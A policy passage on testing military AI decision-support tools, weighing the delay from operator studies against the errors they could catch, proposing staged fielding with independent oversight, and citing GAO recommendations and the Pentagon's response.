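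Whether an operator study is worth the delay depends on the harm it might prevent. Suppose a tool would save one life a month and the study would delay it by six months. Suppose also that there is a one-in-five chance that operators would follow a dangerous error that would eventually kill 50 people, and that the study would find it. On average, the study would save 10 lives (0.2 × 50), while the delay would lose 6. If the chance were one in ten, the study would save only 5 on average, so the delay would do more harm than good. Nobody will know these figures precisely, but anyone who argues for speed or for testing is relying on some estimate of them.

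Testing in stages reduces the harm from delaying a useful tool. An air force could first run a track-labelling tool silently during exercises, then let battle managers use it for tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as choosing which distant tracks to look at first. Meanwhile, a small group of operators could be tested in a simulator with errors deliberately added to the tool's output. The tool would advise on decisions to fire only after operators had passed the simulator test. The Pentagon's instruction supports this approach, since it bases the amount of testing on risk and has separate procedures for urgent purchases.

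Staging also carries risks. A service in a hurry may classify a risky use as safe, and GAO heard concerns that services might use the middle tier to avoid some tests. Crews who have seen the tool do well on easy tasks may trust it too much on hard ones. They may also start using a tool approved only for sorting tracks to judge which ones are hostile. Someone outside the programme should therefore decide when a tool moves to the next stage, and monitoring should cover whether crews use it only for approved tasks.

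In an emergency, a commander may reasonably accept a tool before its operator study is finished. The study should then continue, and crews should know which errors nobody has tested for and have a way to work without the tool.

Involving testers early can avoid much of the delay. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon's test policies require early involvement of testers, repeated testing and continuing input from users. The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the lawmakers' letter, the department had not addressed any of them by August 2026.
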